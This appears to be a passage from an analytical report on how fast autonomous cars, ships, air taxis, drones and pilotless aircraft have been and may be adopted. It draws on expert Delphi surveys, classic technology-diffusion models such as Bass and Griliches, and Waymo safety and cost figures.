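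Regulators already let one person fly some small jets, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, but they can withdraw that permission. Since 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. It ended them in September 2026, citing safety concerns and widespread non-compliance (*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, 2026). A month later, according to Daleo's *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow such flights.

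### Air taxis

Air taxis are small, usually electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few people over short distances. *Roadmap to Early Implementation of Passenger Air Mobility* (Desai, Al Haddad and Antoniou, 2021) describes a two-round Delphi survey run between April and July 2020. Of the 75 experts invited, 51 answered the first round and 34 the second. The experts first listed possible uses, obstacles and hazards in their own words, then rated them on five-point scales in the second round.

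The panel rated medical and emergency flights as the best early use and trips within a city as the worst, because city trips had the most obstacles and the fewest benefits. The hazard its members worried about most was a backlash from local communities. The panel's results contain no launch dates, so its accuracy on timing can't be checked. Companies did give dates, and several planned to start with the city trips that the panel rated worst.

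| Company | Planned start | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EHang, in Dubai | July 2017 | No service |
| Uber | Paid flights in 2023 | Sold the project to Joby in 2020 |
| Volocopter | Paris Olympics, 2024 | No passenger service; insolvent that December |
| Lilium | 2025 | Insolvent in October 2024 |
| Joby | 2024 | Aircraft still not certified at the end of 2025 |

All of these companies except EHang planned to start with a pilot on board, so the delays had little to do with autonomy. Certification was a more likely cause. Experts in the Delphi survey had said that certifying a new kind of aircraft takes longer than most investors will wait, and that it is hard to design one before the certification rules exist. At the end of 2025 no American or European company had a certified air taxi. Joby was carrying passengers around New York by then, but in ordinary piloted helicopters, through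 a business it had bought that August.

The Chinese company EHang designed its passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot from the start. It flew people in a prototype by early 2018, and China's aviation regulator certified its two-seater, the EH216-S, in October 2023. In March 2025 the regulator licensed two operators to carry paying passengers, initially on sightseeing flights. Staff on the ground monitor the aircraft, so these flights count as first service in the strict sense only if no one has to watch each one constantly.

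The Delphi survey is little help in judging this choice of market because it is inconsistent about leisure flights. Desai and colleagues put them among the uses with few obstacles and medium benefits in their discussion, but among the most complex uses, with the lowest benefits, in their conclusion.

EHang got permission for a limited pilotless service before companies elsewhere got permission for the supposedly easier version with a pilot. Driverless taxis followed a similar order. Part of the reason for EHang's lead is that it had one regulator willing to write rules around its aircraft, while its Western rivals sought approval under much more demanding standards.

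### Parcel drones and shared airspace

In December 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said drones could be delivering the company's parcels in four or five years. Amazon made its first trial delivery to a customer in England in December 2016, ahead of that schedule. Regular deliveries to American customers began in December 2022, in one small town in California and one in Texas. The forecast was about right for when drone delivery would be feasible, but four or five years too early for regular service.

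Medical deliveries came sooner. In October 2016, the company Zipline started flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, where roads were slow and the government was the customer. That fits the Delphi panel's preference for medical flights, though the panel was judging passenger aircraft and knew about Zipline when it answered.

Drones still deliver few parcels. Zipline, one of the largest operators, completed its millionth delivery in April 2024, after seven and a half years. American carriers deliver about 22 billion parcels a year, or a million in less than half an hour.

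In 2012 the US Congress told the FAA to integrate civilian drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA's first general rules for small commercial drones, which took effect in August 2016, required operators to keep the drone in sight. Parcel companies had to apply for individual permission to fly farther. In August 2025, almost ten years after the deadline, the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight.

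The same agency badly underestimated commercial drone use. In November 2013 its head, Michael Huerta, expected about 7,500 commercial drones within five years of the rules taking effect. By the end of 2018, less than two and a half years after the rules took effect, owners had registered about 277,000. Most were small and flown by remote control by a person nearby, to take photographs or inspect roofs, crops and building sites. They were cheap, and buyers didn't need anyone else's cooperation. Adoption forecasts can therefore be far too low, at least when the product is cheap and a person stays in control.

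### A user that needs no passengers

An air force does not have to reassure passengers or compete for customers, and it decides for itself which aircraft to fly. If customers and civil regulators were the only causes of delay, military forecasts should give much earlier dates for autonomy than civil ones.

Sigala (2019), in *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, used a two-round Delphi survey to ask what uncrewed aircraft would do within twenty years. The eight panelists were three drone pilots, three people who worked on buying or testing drones, and two academics. They listed missions and rated each from 1 (a pilot controls everything remotely) to 5 (full autonomy).

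The panel rated current surveillance missions at about 2.4 on average and expected future ones to exceed 4, the level at which a person only supervises. Most experts rated current attack missions at 1, and the panel's average rating for future ones was 3.6. The two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable, because in the first round each expert rated only the missions they had named. The panel agreed on ten of twelve kinds of future mission, but not on missile defence or operations against satellites.

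So even this panel did not expect full autonomy in most missions by 2039. The obstacles it rated most important were the need for data for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, which scored 3.5 out of 4, and the need for better data links. It also gave a high rating to the time the military takes to develop and buy equipment. One academic also doubted that ground troops would trust automated aircraft to attack targets close to them.

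The pilots expected less autonomy than the other experts did. They operate the aircraft and know their faults, though they may also have been reluctant to forecast the end of their own jobs. With two or three people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Sigala also suspects that one expert read a rating scale backwards, which would matter in a panel of eight.

The forecast cannot be scored until 2039, but there has been progress on one mission the panel expected, flying uncrewed aircraft as escorts or decoys beside crewed fighters. Two companies' prototypes for that role first flew in the second half of 2025.

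### Japan's forecasts for airliners and passenger drones

Few aviation studies have asked experts for both a feasibility date and an adoption date. NISTEP's 2019 survey is the clearest exception. Sigala asked what would be possible within twenty years. *A Sectoral Strategic Roadmapping Framework for Combining Regulatory and Industry Perspectives* (Laplante, Armellini and Deschamps, 2026) used Delphi to plan for air taxis and drones in Canada, and sorted the resulting topics by maturity.

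The Japanese panel forecast that pilotless airliners would become feasible in 2028 and enter use in 2032. Under NISTEP's generous definition of feasibility, the first date was arguably too late, because in 2020 Airbus finished a series of tests in which a large airliner taxied, took off and landed by itself using cameras, with pilots on board. But an airliner without pilots must also handle emergencies, and Rutten and colleagues judge that current automation cannot match a trained pilot's decisions in them. If feasibility includes that ability, 2028 is almost certainly too early.

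The 2032 date will almost certainly be missed. No manufacturer has launched a pilotless airliner, and the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 took seven and nine years from launch to first service. Even a programme launched today, with a willing regulator, would probably miss the date. Autonomous cars and ships may meet the panel's adoption dates in some limited form, such as cars confined to quiet streets. A limited form of pilotless airliner is hard to imagine, because an airline cannot restrict an aircraft carrying two hundred passengers to similarly easy conditions.

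For drones or flying cars that carry people in cities, the panel forecast feasibility in 2029 and adoption in 2033. EHang's certificate came in 2023, so the feasibility date was about six years too late, much like the dates for driverless taxis and self-navigating ships. Japan has moved more slowly. In 2018 its government aimed for commercial flights in 2023, but at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, where organisers had hoped to carry paying passengers, companies gave only demonstration flights. The Japanese manufacturer SkyDrive has been aiming for 2028, so adoption by 2033 remains achievable. An air taxi with a pilot on board would also satisfy NISTEP's topic.

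## How new technologies have spread

NISTEP's panel estimated that autonomous taxi services, cargo ships and airliners would each come into use in Japan four years after the technology worked. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have measured how long earlier technologies took to spread and studied why some spread faster than others. Much of their work builds on a study of how farmers adopted hybrid corn.

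### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred plants and yields about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. American farmers took it up at very different times. To explain this, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn land sown with hybrid seed in each state and crop district and fitted a logistic curve to it:

share in year t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

The curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, climbs fastest at half its final level, and then flattens. K is the ceiling it approaches, b is the slope, and a sets the origin, the date when the rise begins. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explained why all three varied from place to place.

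When a region started planting hybrid corn depended on seed companies. Parts of Iowa reached 10 percent hybrid corn in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and companies began where they could sell the most seed. Southern farmers were late mainly because good hybrids for their land did not exist until the mid-1940s. Driverless taxis are spreading in a similar way. Companies prepare each city separately, so most people could not take one even if they wanted to.

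The adoption curve was steeper where adopting was more profitable. With a slope of 1, an area goes from 12 to 88 percent adoption in four years, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight. The percentage gain in yield was about the same everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more corn per acre. At 15 percent, an acre that yields 50 bushels gains 7.5, and an acre that yields 20 gains 3. Yield per acre and the amount of corn on each farm explained much of the difference in adoption speed between areas.

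The ceiling on adoption also depended on profit. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt used hybrid seed on nearly all their corn land, but in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota the share had settled at 30 to 60 percent. Griliches warned that better hybrids could raise these ceilings, and American farmers did eventually plant hybrids almost everywhere. A forecaster who treated the 1959 ceilings as permanent would have greatly underestimated later adoption there. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) reassessed the role of profitability with newer data and better estimation methods.

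These curves begin when farmers can buy the seed. The breeding method behind commercial hybrids dates from 1918, and large-scale sales began in the early 1930s, so more than a decade passed before even Iowa's curve started.

### Rogers's adopter groups

Sociologists had studied which individuals among the same farmers adopted first. Griliches thought education and personality mattered for that question but largely cancelled out in comparisons between regions. He admitted that the two explanations were hard to separate, because poor farmers usually had poor corn land.

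The sociologist Everett Rogers brought together hundreds of such studies in the 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Rogers divided adopters into five groups. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* lists them as innovators (2.5 percent), early adopters (13.5 percent), the early majority (34 percent), the late majority (34 percent) and laggards (16 percent).

Rogers calculated the percentage of adopters in each group from an assumed bell curve of adoption dates, not from measurements. He divided the curve at its mean and at set numbers of standard deviations from it, so the groups have the same sizes for every innovation. The percentages also count only people who eventually adopt. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether a product has reached its "early adopters" without knowing how many people will eventually use it, which is usually what the forecaster is trying to find out.

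According to Rogers, an innovation spreads faster if people think it is clearly better than what they have, if it fits their habits, if it is simple, if they can try it on a small scale, and if they can see how it worked for others. Farmers could try hybrid corn on a few acres, and almost none planted all their land with it the first time. A passenger can try a driverless taxi for the price of one ride, but a shipowner has to pay for a whole ship to try a crewless one.

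### How machines spread among firms

In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of twelve innovations in the American coal, steel, brewing and railroad industries. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, half of the major firms had begun using an innovation within five to ten years on average, though the range was wide.

*Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) models a firm as more likely to adopt an innovation if many other firms already use it and if it is profitable, and less likely if it requires a large investment for a firm of its size. Profitability and cost together explained about nine-tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread. However, the 1965 version of the equation has six fitted numbers for about a dozen innovations, so a close fit is unsurprising.

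Railroads were slow to adopt new technologies. The diesel locomotive took about fifteen years to spread to all the major railroads, and car retarders, which are brakes built into the track of a sorting yard, took thirty. For innovations with the same profitability and relative cost, spreading from 10 to 90 percent of firms took about fourteen years longer in railroads than in brewing. Mansfield suggested that cautious managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway labour might be partly responsible.

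After a firm buys its first new machine, it still has to replace its old ones. Mansfield followed thirty railroads from when diesels made up 10 percent of their locomotives to when they made up 90 percent. This took nine years on average. Six railroads needed three or four years, and three needed fourteen or more. Firms that started late usually caught up by switching faster.

Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, added that an innovation spreads more slowly if users need new kinds of knowledge or several organisations have to coordinate. An autonomous ship needs both, because its owner, port, insurer and regulator all have to prepare for it.

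Metcalfe warns against assuming that the parameters of a diffusion curve stay fixed. Suppliers cut prices and improve the product as it spreads. Makers of the older technology improve theirs too, which historians call the sailing ship effect because builders made better sailing ships after steamships appeared. Something similar may be happening with cars, as driver assistance keeps improving. Nearly half of the industry leaders in McKinsey's 2025 survey expected the mass market for private cars to settle on driver assistance.

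### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, turned these ideas into a formula for forecasting sales in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass tested it on the sales of eleven consumer durables and then used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, derive the formula in a few steps. Each year, a person who has not yet bought the product has a chance of buying it equal to

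p + q × N(t) / N̄

Multiplying this chance by the number of people who have not yet bought, N̄ − N(t), gives the number of new buyers:

n(t) = pN̄ + (q − p)N(t) − (q / N̄)[N(t)]²

- **t** is the number of years since launch.
- **n(t)** is the number of people buying for the first time, per year, at time t.
- **N(t)** is the number who have bought by then.
- **N̄** is the market potential, the number who will ever buy.
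- **p** is the coefficient of innovation, the yearly chance that someone buys whatever other people do.
- **q** is the coefficient of imitation, which sets how much that chance rises as more people buy.

If q is larger than p, sales rise to a peak and then fall. The peak comes ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, that is 2.54 / 0.41, or about 6.2 years. With p = 0.003 and the same q, it is 4.84 / 0.383, or about 12.6 years.

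| Years after launch | Share of eventual buyers, p = 0.03 | Share of eventual buyers, p = 0.003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 81% | 26% |
| 15 | 97% | 71% |

A product with a tenth as many spontaneous buyers takes about twice as long to reach peak sales. The number of these buyers is hard to estimate before launch because nobody has bought the product yet. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports published averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With q at 0.38, that range of p puts the peak from 6 to more than 16 years after launch.

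Forecasters can estimate the coefficients from the product's own sales, but Lilien and colleagues recommend at least four observations, and by then a company has already made its main investments. Forecasters can instead borrow coefficients from a similar product, but the forecast then depends on which product and market they choose. Car makers began selling modern electric cars in both the United States and Norway around 2011. By 2024 these cars made up about 8 percent of new sales in the United States and 89 percent in Norway, where tax breaks made them cheap. Either country's coefficients would give a precise curve for driverless cars, but the two curves would be very different.

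Borrowed coefficients also make forecasts too optimistic, because researchers have mostly studied products that succeeded. Products that failed left few sales to study.

*Diffusion of New Products* describes the Bass pattern as one that has recurred for many products in many countries. But time in the model starts at launch, so it cannot predict when launch will happen. Nobody has launched a single-pilot airliner, so a Bass curve for one has no starting date, even if p and q are well chosen. The forecaster has to estimate separately how long permission, cost and other obstacles will delay the launch.

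### Between launch and rapid growth

Sales of many new products stay low for years and then suddenly climb. In a 1997 study of 31 household products sold in the United States, the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis measured the time from launch to "takeoff", the first large, sustained jump in sales. Takeoff came about 18 years after launch on average for products launched before the Second World War, and about six years after launch for later products. At takeoff, a typical post-war product had reached 1.7 percent of its market, and its price had fallen to 63 percent of the launch price.

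Takeoff times also vary by type of product. In a 2003 study of sixteen European countries, Tellis and two colleagues found that kitchen and laundry appliances took about eight years to take off, compared with about two for entertainment and information products.

If Waymo took off in 2024, it did so a little under four years after its first service in Arizona. That is faster than the post-war average for household products, though Waymo's market share was far below their average of 1.7 percent at takeoff. The average makes household products look faster to take off than they are, because Golder and Tellis included only products that did take off.

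### From one country to another

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of fifteen technologies to 166 countries over about two centuries. It estimates an average adoption lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. The lag doesn't measure what share of people use the technology.

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country has become much shorter. It averaged roughly 120 years for steam and motor ships, 50 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag about four years shorter. Part of this decline may come from the data, which end in the early 2000s. For an invention from 1983, the data cannot include lags longer than about twenty years, because countries that took longer would not have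 adopted it yet.

Comin and Hobijn also had to infer many of the arrival dates from the shape of later growth, because few countries recorded the first use. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively people use them has widened. So a technology that reaches a country after a short lag will not necessarily spread quickly there.

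### Replacing a fleet

Vehicles last a long time, which slows adoption even when everyone wants the new kind. Suppose owners replace one fifteenth of a country's cars each year, always scrapping the oldest. If every new car were driverless from today, half of the fleet would be driverless after about 7.5 years. A fleet of ships that last 25 years would take 12.5 years.

Both figures are best cases. If owners scrapped vehicles at random, for example after accidents, some of the scrapped cars would already be driverless, and reaching half of the fleet would take about 10 years for cars and 17 for ships. New sales would also take time to switch. If driverless cars rose steadily from none to all of new sales over 20 years, they would make up half of new sales after 10 years but half of the fleet only after 17.5.

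If cars are replaced every fifteen years, every new car would have had to be driverless from about mid-2022 for the public's median forecast of 2030 to come true.

Owners can replace vehicles sooner if the savings are large enough. If railroads had scrapped locomotives only after 25 years of service, going from 10 to 90 percent diesel would have taken at least twenty years, but it took nine. Railroads scrapped steam engines that still worked because diesels cost much less to run. Mansfield also tested whether durable old equipment slowed an innovation's spread among firms. The effect was in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance.

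Taxis can also make driverless cars' share of trips rise much faster than their share of vehicles, because one driverless taxi can work most of the day while a private car stands parked.

### Scenarios for automated cars

Transport planners need adoption forecasts because a road or railway that opens in 2035 has to suit the traffic of 2050. In 2016, Kohli and Willumsen ran a two-round Delphi survey of 45 expert traffic modellers (*Traffic Forecasting and Autonomous Vehicles*). They asked when the public would be able to buy a car that drives itself with nobody on board, and when such cars would make up 10 and 20 percent of all cars.

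| | On sale | 10% of cars | 20% of cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and Canada | 2021 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Western Europe | 2025 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Latin America | 2026 | 2039 | 2045 |
| All respondents | 2023 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Standard deviation, all respondents | 2.9 years | 7.0 years | 8.5 years |

The dates are averages, and each region had only seven to thirteen respondents. Kohli and Willumsen concluded that planners could assume the cars would be on sale by 2026 at the latest. That year is nearly over, and the cars are still not generally on sale to private buyers.

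The experts' adoption dates also imply that driverless cars would sell very quickly. If cars are replaced every fifteen years, driverless cars would have to average about 17 percent of new sales from their launch in 2023 to make up 10 percent of the fleet by 2032. Electric cars in the United States had reached only half that share after more than a decade.

Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, used the Bass model instead in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025). They modelled three adoption paths to 2050 for the EU and the United Kingdom, each starting in the year when a level of automation reaches 1 percent of new cars.

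| Reaches 1% of new cars | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3 | 2030 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Level 4 | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Level 5 | After 2050 | 2045 | 2035 |

The baseline probably overestimated sales of Level 3 cars in Europe in 2025. One percent of new cars would have been more than 100,000 cars, and car makers sold far fewer.

Too few Level 4 cars have been sold to private buyers to estimate an adoption curve, so Duboz and colleagues had to take every number from other sources.

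| Input | Value for Level 4 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting year | 2030, 2035 or 2040 | 28 publications that disagreed widely, then interviews with seven experts |
| p | 0.002 in every scenario | Studies of other new car technologies |
| q | 0.26 in the slow scenario, 0.335 in the baseline | Chosen so that the curves match other people's forecasts |
| Market potential | 111 to 146 million cars | Projected car sales, adjusted after the interviews |

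Duboz and colleagues set the values of q by adjusting the baseline until Level 2 cars reached 39 percent of new sales in 2025, as the consultancy Roland Berger had projected, and Level 3 cars reached 8 percent in 2030, a figure from two other forecasters. The steepness of the curve therefore comes from earlier forecasts. One of the interviewed experts thought 25 to 30 percent was more realistic for Level 2.

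The expert panel was also small. Seven of the twelve people invited accepted, including one from a company that works on autonomous shipping. Five of the seven considered Level 5 utopian and did not expect it by 2050. One suggested 2045, the date used in the baseline.

The printed value of q for the fast scenario is 0.04, much lower than in the slow scenario. With that value, sales would peak about 71 years after launch, so it is probably a misprint. If the intended value was 0.4, sales would peak after about 13 years, compared with 15 in the baseline and 19 in the slow scenario.

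On that reading, Level 4 sales would peak around 2043 in the fast scenario and 2059 in the slow one. Ten years of the sixteen-year gap come from the choice of starting year, which the Bass model cannot predict, and only about six from the speed of diffusion.

The baseline also assumes high initial adoption. Multiplying p by the market potential gives about 220,000 Level 4 cars in the first year, roughly sixty times as many as Waymo's ten largest local fleets had in 2026, six years after its service began.

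Duboz and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients are constant over time, that the model omits subsidies and changes in regulation, and that one set of coefficients covers 28 national markets. Planners can reasonably use the scenarios to compare the effects of different assumptions, but not to determine which assumption is right. The economic results are uncertain for the same reason, with added value by 2050 of about €950 billion in the slow scenario and €2.6 trillion in the fast one.

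### Smartphones and chatbots

Some recent technologies have spread much faster than cars or locomotives. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and according to the Pew Research Center, 35 percent of American adults had a smartphone by 2011 and 81 percent by 2019. But IBM had sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994. Smartphones took four years to reach a third of American adults if measured from the iPhone's release, but 17 years if measured from the IBM phone's.

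Chatbots have spread even faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

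Much of the difference between how fast the internet and ChatGPT spread comes from what people already owned. The first internet users often had to buy a computer and a modem, whereas ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already had, and a basic version was free. People could try it within a minute, without replacing any equipment. Lilien and colleagues point out that the basic Bass model ignores such dependence between products, although many innovations depend on others having spread first.

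Weekly use of a chatbot is also a low threshold for adoption, since asking one question a week is enough to meet it. A company that hands work to AI agents has to give them access to its systems and reorganise jobs around them, so agents could spread more like diesel locomotives did on the railroads.

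## What holds back a system that already works

The Bass model starts at launch, so it cannot explain why a launch comes late. People usually blame late launches on safety, rare situations, cost, the law, public distrust or missing infrastructure. Each explanation has supporting evidence but does not fit at least one case.

### Proof of safety

In 2013 the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher.

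1. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. At the human rate, F = 0.0000000109. The chance of getting through a mile without a death is R = 1 − F.
2. If the miles are independent, the chance of n miles in a row without a death is Rⁿ.
3. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver could get through n miles by luck. For 95 percent confidence, the chance of such luck must be no more than 5 percent, so Rⁿ = 0.05.
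4. Taking logarithms, n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the test. One death during the test would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes much longer if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The size of the assumed improvement matters more, though. If driverless cars caused 80 percent fewer deaths, they would have an 87 percent chance of passing a test of 578 million miles.

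By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. But at least two people had died in crashes involving them. In the first crash, described in Miller's *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026), a Tesla doing 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025, killing someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo. In the second, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and fell into the path of another car.

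Neither death looks like Waymo's fault, but both count in the comparison because the human rate includes every death, whoever caused it. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human one. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatalities. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a third death, in Dallas in August, when a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo. Three deaths raise the mileage needed for that test to about 711 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in 2028 if there were no more deaths.

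Injuries are far more common, so the evidence on them is far stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The estimate has barely changed as the miles have accumulated, since *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, over only 7.1 million miles, that found an 80 percent reduction.

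*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, covers 736 reported crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers ignore, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found that 22 percent met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For all crashes worth reporting to the police, the difference ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

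Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the city streets they use. The figures do not cover freeways, snow or other companies, most of which do not publish their driverless mileage. They also combine every version of the software. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional.

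According to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, researchers at Hunter College put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The widely reported figure was based on three serious Waymo crashes, one of them a bump at a red light. The researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

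None of this proof existed when Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a driver that year, less than a thousandth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Arizona did not wait for statistics on deaths, which Kalra and Paddock had argued nobody could collect in advance. They recommended pilot services and rules that change as evidence comes in.

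Aviation authorities demand proof of safety first, as the European single-pilot study showed. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) puts the standard for airliners at one failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through flight hours alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 800 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day. Manufacturers therefore have to argue from the design, with backup systems and tests of each part, which is much harder for software that learned its behaviour from examples. The need to prove safety explains a good deal of the delay in aviation, but much less of the delay for road vehicles.

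### Rare situations

The last few percent of situations take much of the work because each one is hard to find and fixing it prevents few failures. Suppose a car fails in a hundred kinds of situation, each of which comes up once in 10 million miles, so that it fails once every 100,000 miles overall. By the formula above, the engineers must drive about 30 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting any particular one, whereas a problem that comes up every thousand miles would have appeared on the first day. Fixing one of the hundred removes only 1 percent of the failures.

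Waymo's serious crashes show which problems remain after the common ones are fixed. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo had made a mistake, it had usually stopped in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped for, and it stopped in a traffic lane. Two minutes later, a driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

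Engineers can't write a simple rule for whether a driverless car should stay put or move after an accident. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In 2023, a Cruise car pulled over after a crash and dragged a woman about 20 feet.

But Waymo opened its service long before solving such cases, by keeping to streets where a stuck car could stop and wait for remote help. Rare situations therefore limit where a system operates more than whether it launches.

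Some problems appear only at scale. In April 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan at once, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A pilot with ten cars could not have revealed that problem.

### Cost

Removing the driver saves money only if the replacement costs less. The saving for each hour a taxi works is

driver's cost − (remote supervisor's cost / cars per supervisor) − extra cost of the vehicle

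In an invented example with round figures, a driver costs $25 an hour and a remote supervisor costs $40, including the office and equipment. Sensors and computers add $100,000 to the price of a car that runs 15 hours a day for five years, or 27,375 hours in all. They cost $3.65 an hour. If they added $300,000, they would cost $10.96 an hour.

| Cars per supervisor | Saving per hour, $100,000 extra | Saving per hour, $300,000 extra |
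| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −$18.65 | −$25.96 |
| 2 | $1.35 | −$5.96 |
| 5 | $13.35 | $6.04 |
| 20 | $19.35 | $12.04 |
| 50 | $20.55 | $13.24 |

Raising the number of cars per supervisor from one to five determines whether the business is viable. Going from 20 to 50 saves only about a dollar an hour more, and by then the price of the car matters more. Hours of use matter just as much. A private car that drives one hour a day would spread the $100,000 over 1,825 hours in five years, or about $55 an hour, which is more than a chauffeur costs. The example leaves out cleaning, charging and empty miles, which make the real saving smaller.

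Companies rarely publish their ratio of staff to vehicles, but Waymo's can be roughly estimated from the Californian figures. Its staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. At three minutes each, that came to about 8,100 hours of work, so on average fewer than four people were busy at any moment, for a fleet of about 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo needs many more than four on duty, because requests come in bunches and a stuck car blocks traffic, but even 40 would be one person for about 50 cars. Ships have a much lower ratio of vessels to staff. The Norwegian control centre was still testing three vessels per person in 2026, though automating a ship can also save the wages of a larger crew.

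According to *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, pilotless airliners could cut operating costs by 10 to 15 percent, but certification, cybersecurity and new ground facilities would probably offset the saving.

However, the Yara Birkeland and Japan's subsidised ships show that a poor return doesn't keep the first autonomous ships from sailing. Cost is a bigger obstacle to widespread adoption.

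### Law and liability

Japanese experts named legal change more often than any other need, and the binding maritime code will not apply before 2032. The delay from law alone is hard to measure because the technology usually improves while the rules are being changed. It is easier to isolate in San Francisco, where California let Waymo carry passengers without a driver for free from November 2022 but did not let it charge them until August 2023. The cars were already carrying passengers, so the rules held back paid service by about nine months.

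New York has waited longer for robotaxis. The city allowed Waymo to test eight cars with a driver at the wheel and no passengers, but that permit expired in March 2026, according to Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*. The state's governor also withdrew support for a bill that would have allowed the service outside the city. Concern for drivers' jobs may be the main reason robotaxis remain illegal in New York, as City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, says. But Waymo also has little experience of driverless operation in snow, so the governor's support would not have guaranteed a service.

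Legal permission can come years before a service does. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, but no company offered the public rides in them there until Cruise opened in Austin at the end of 2022.

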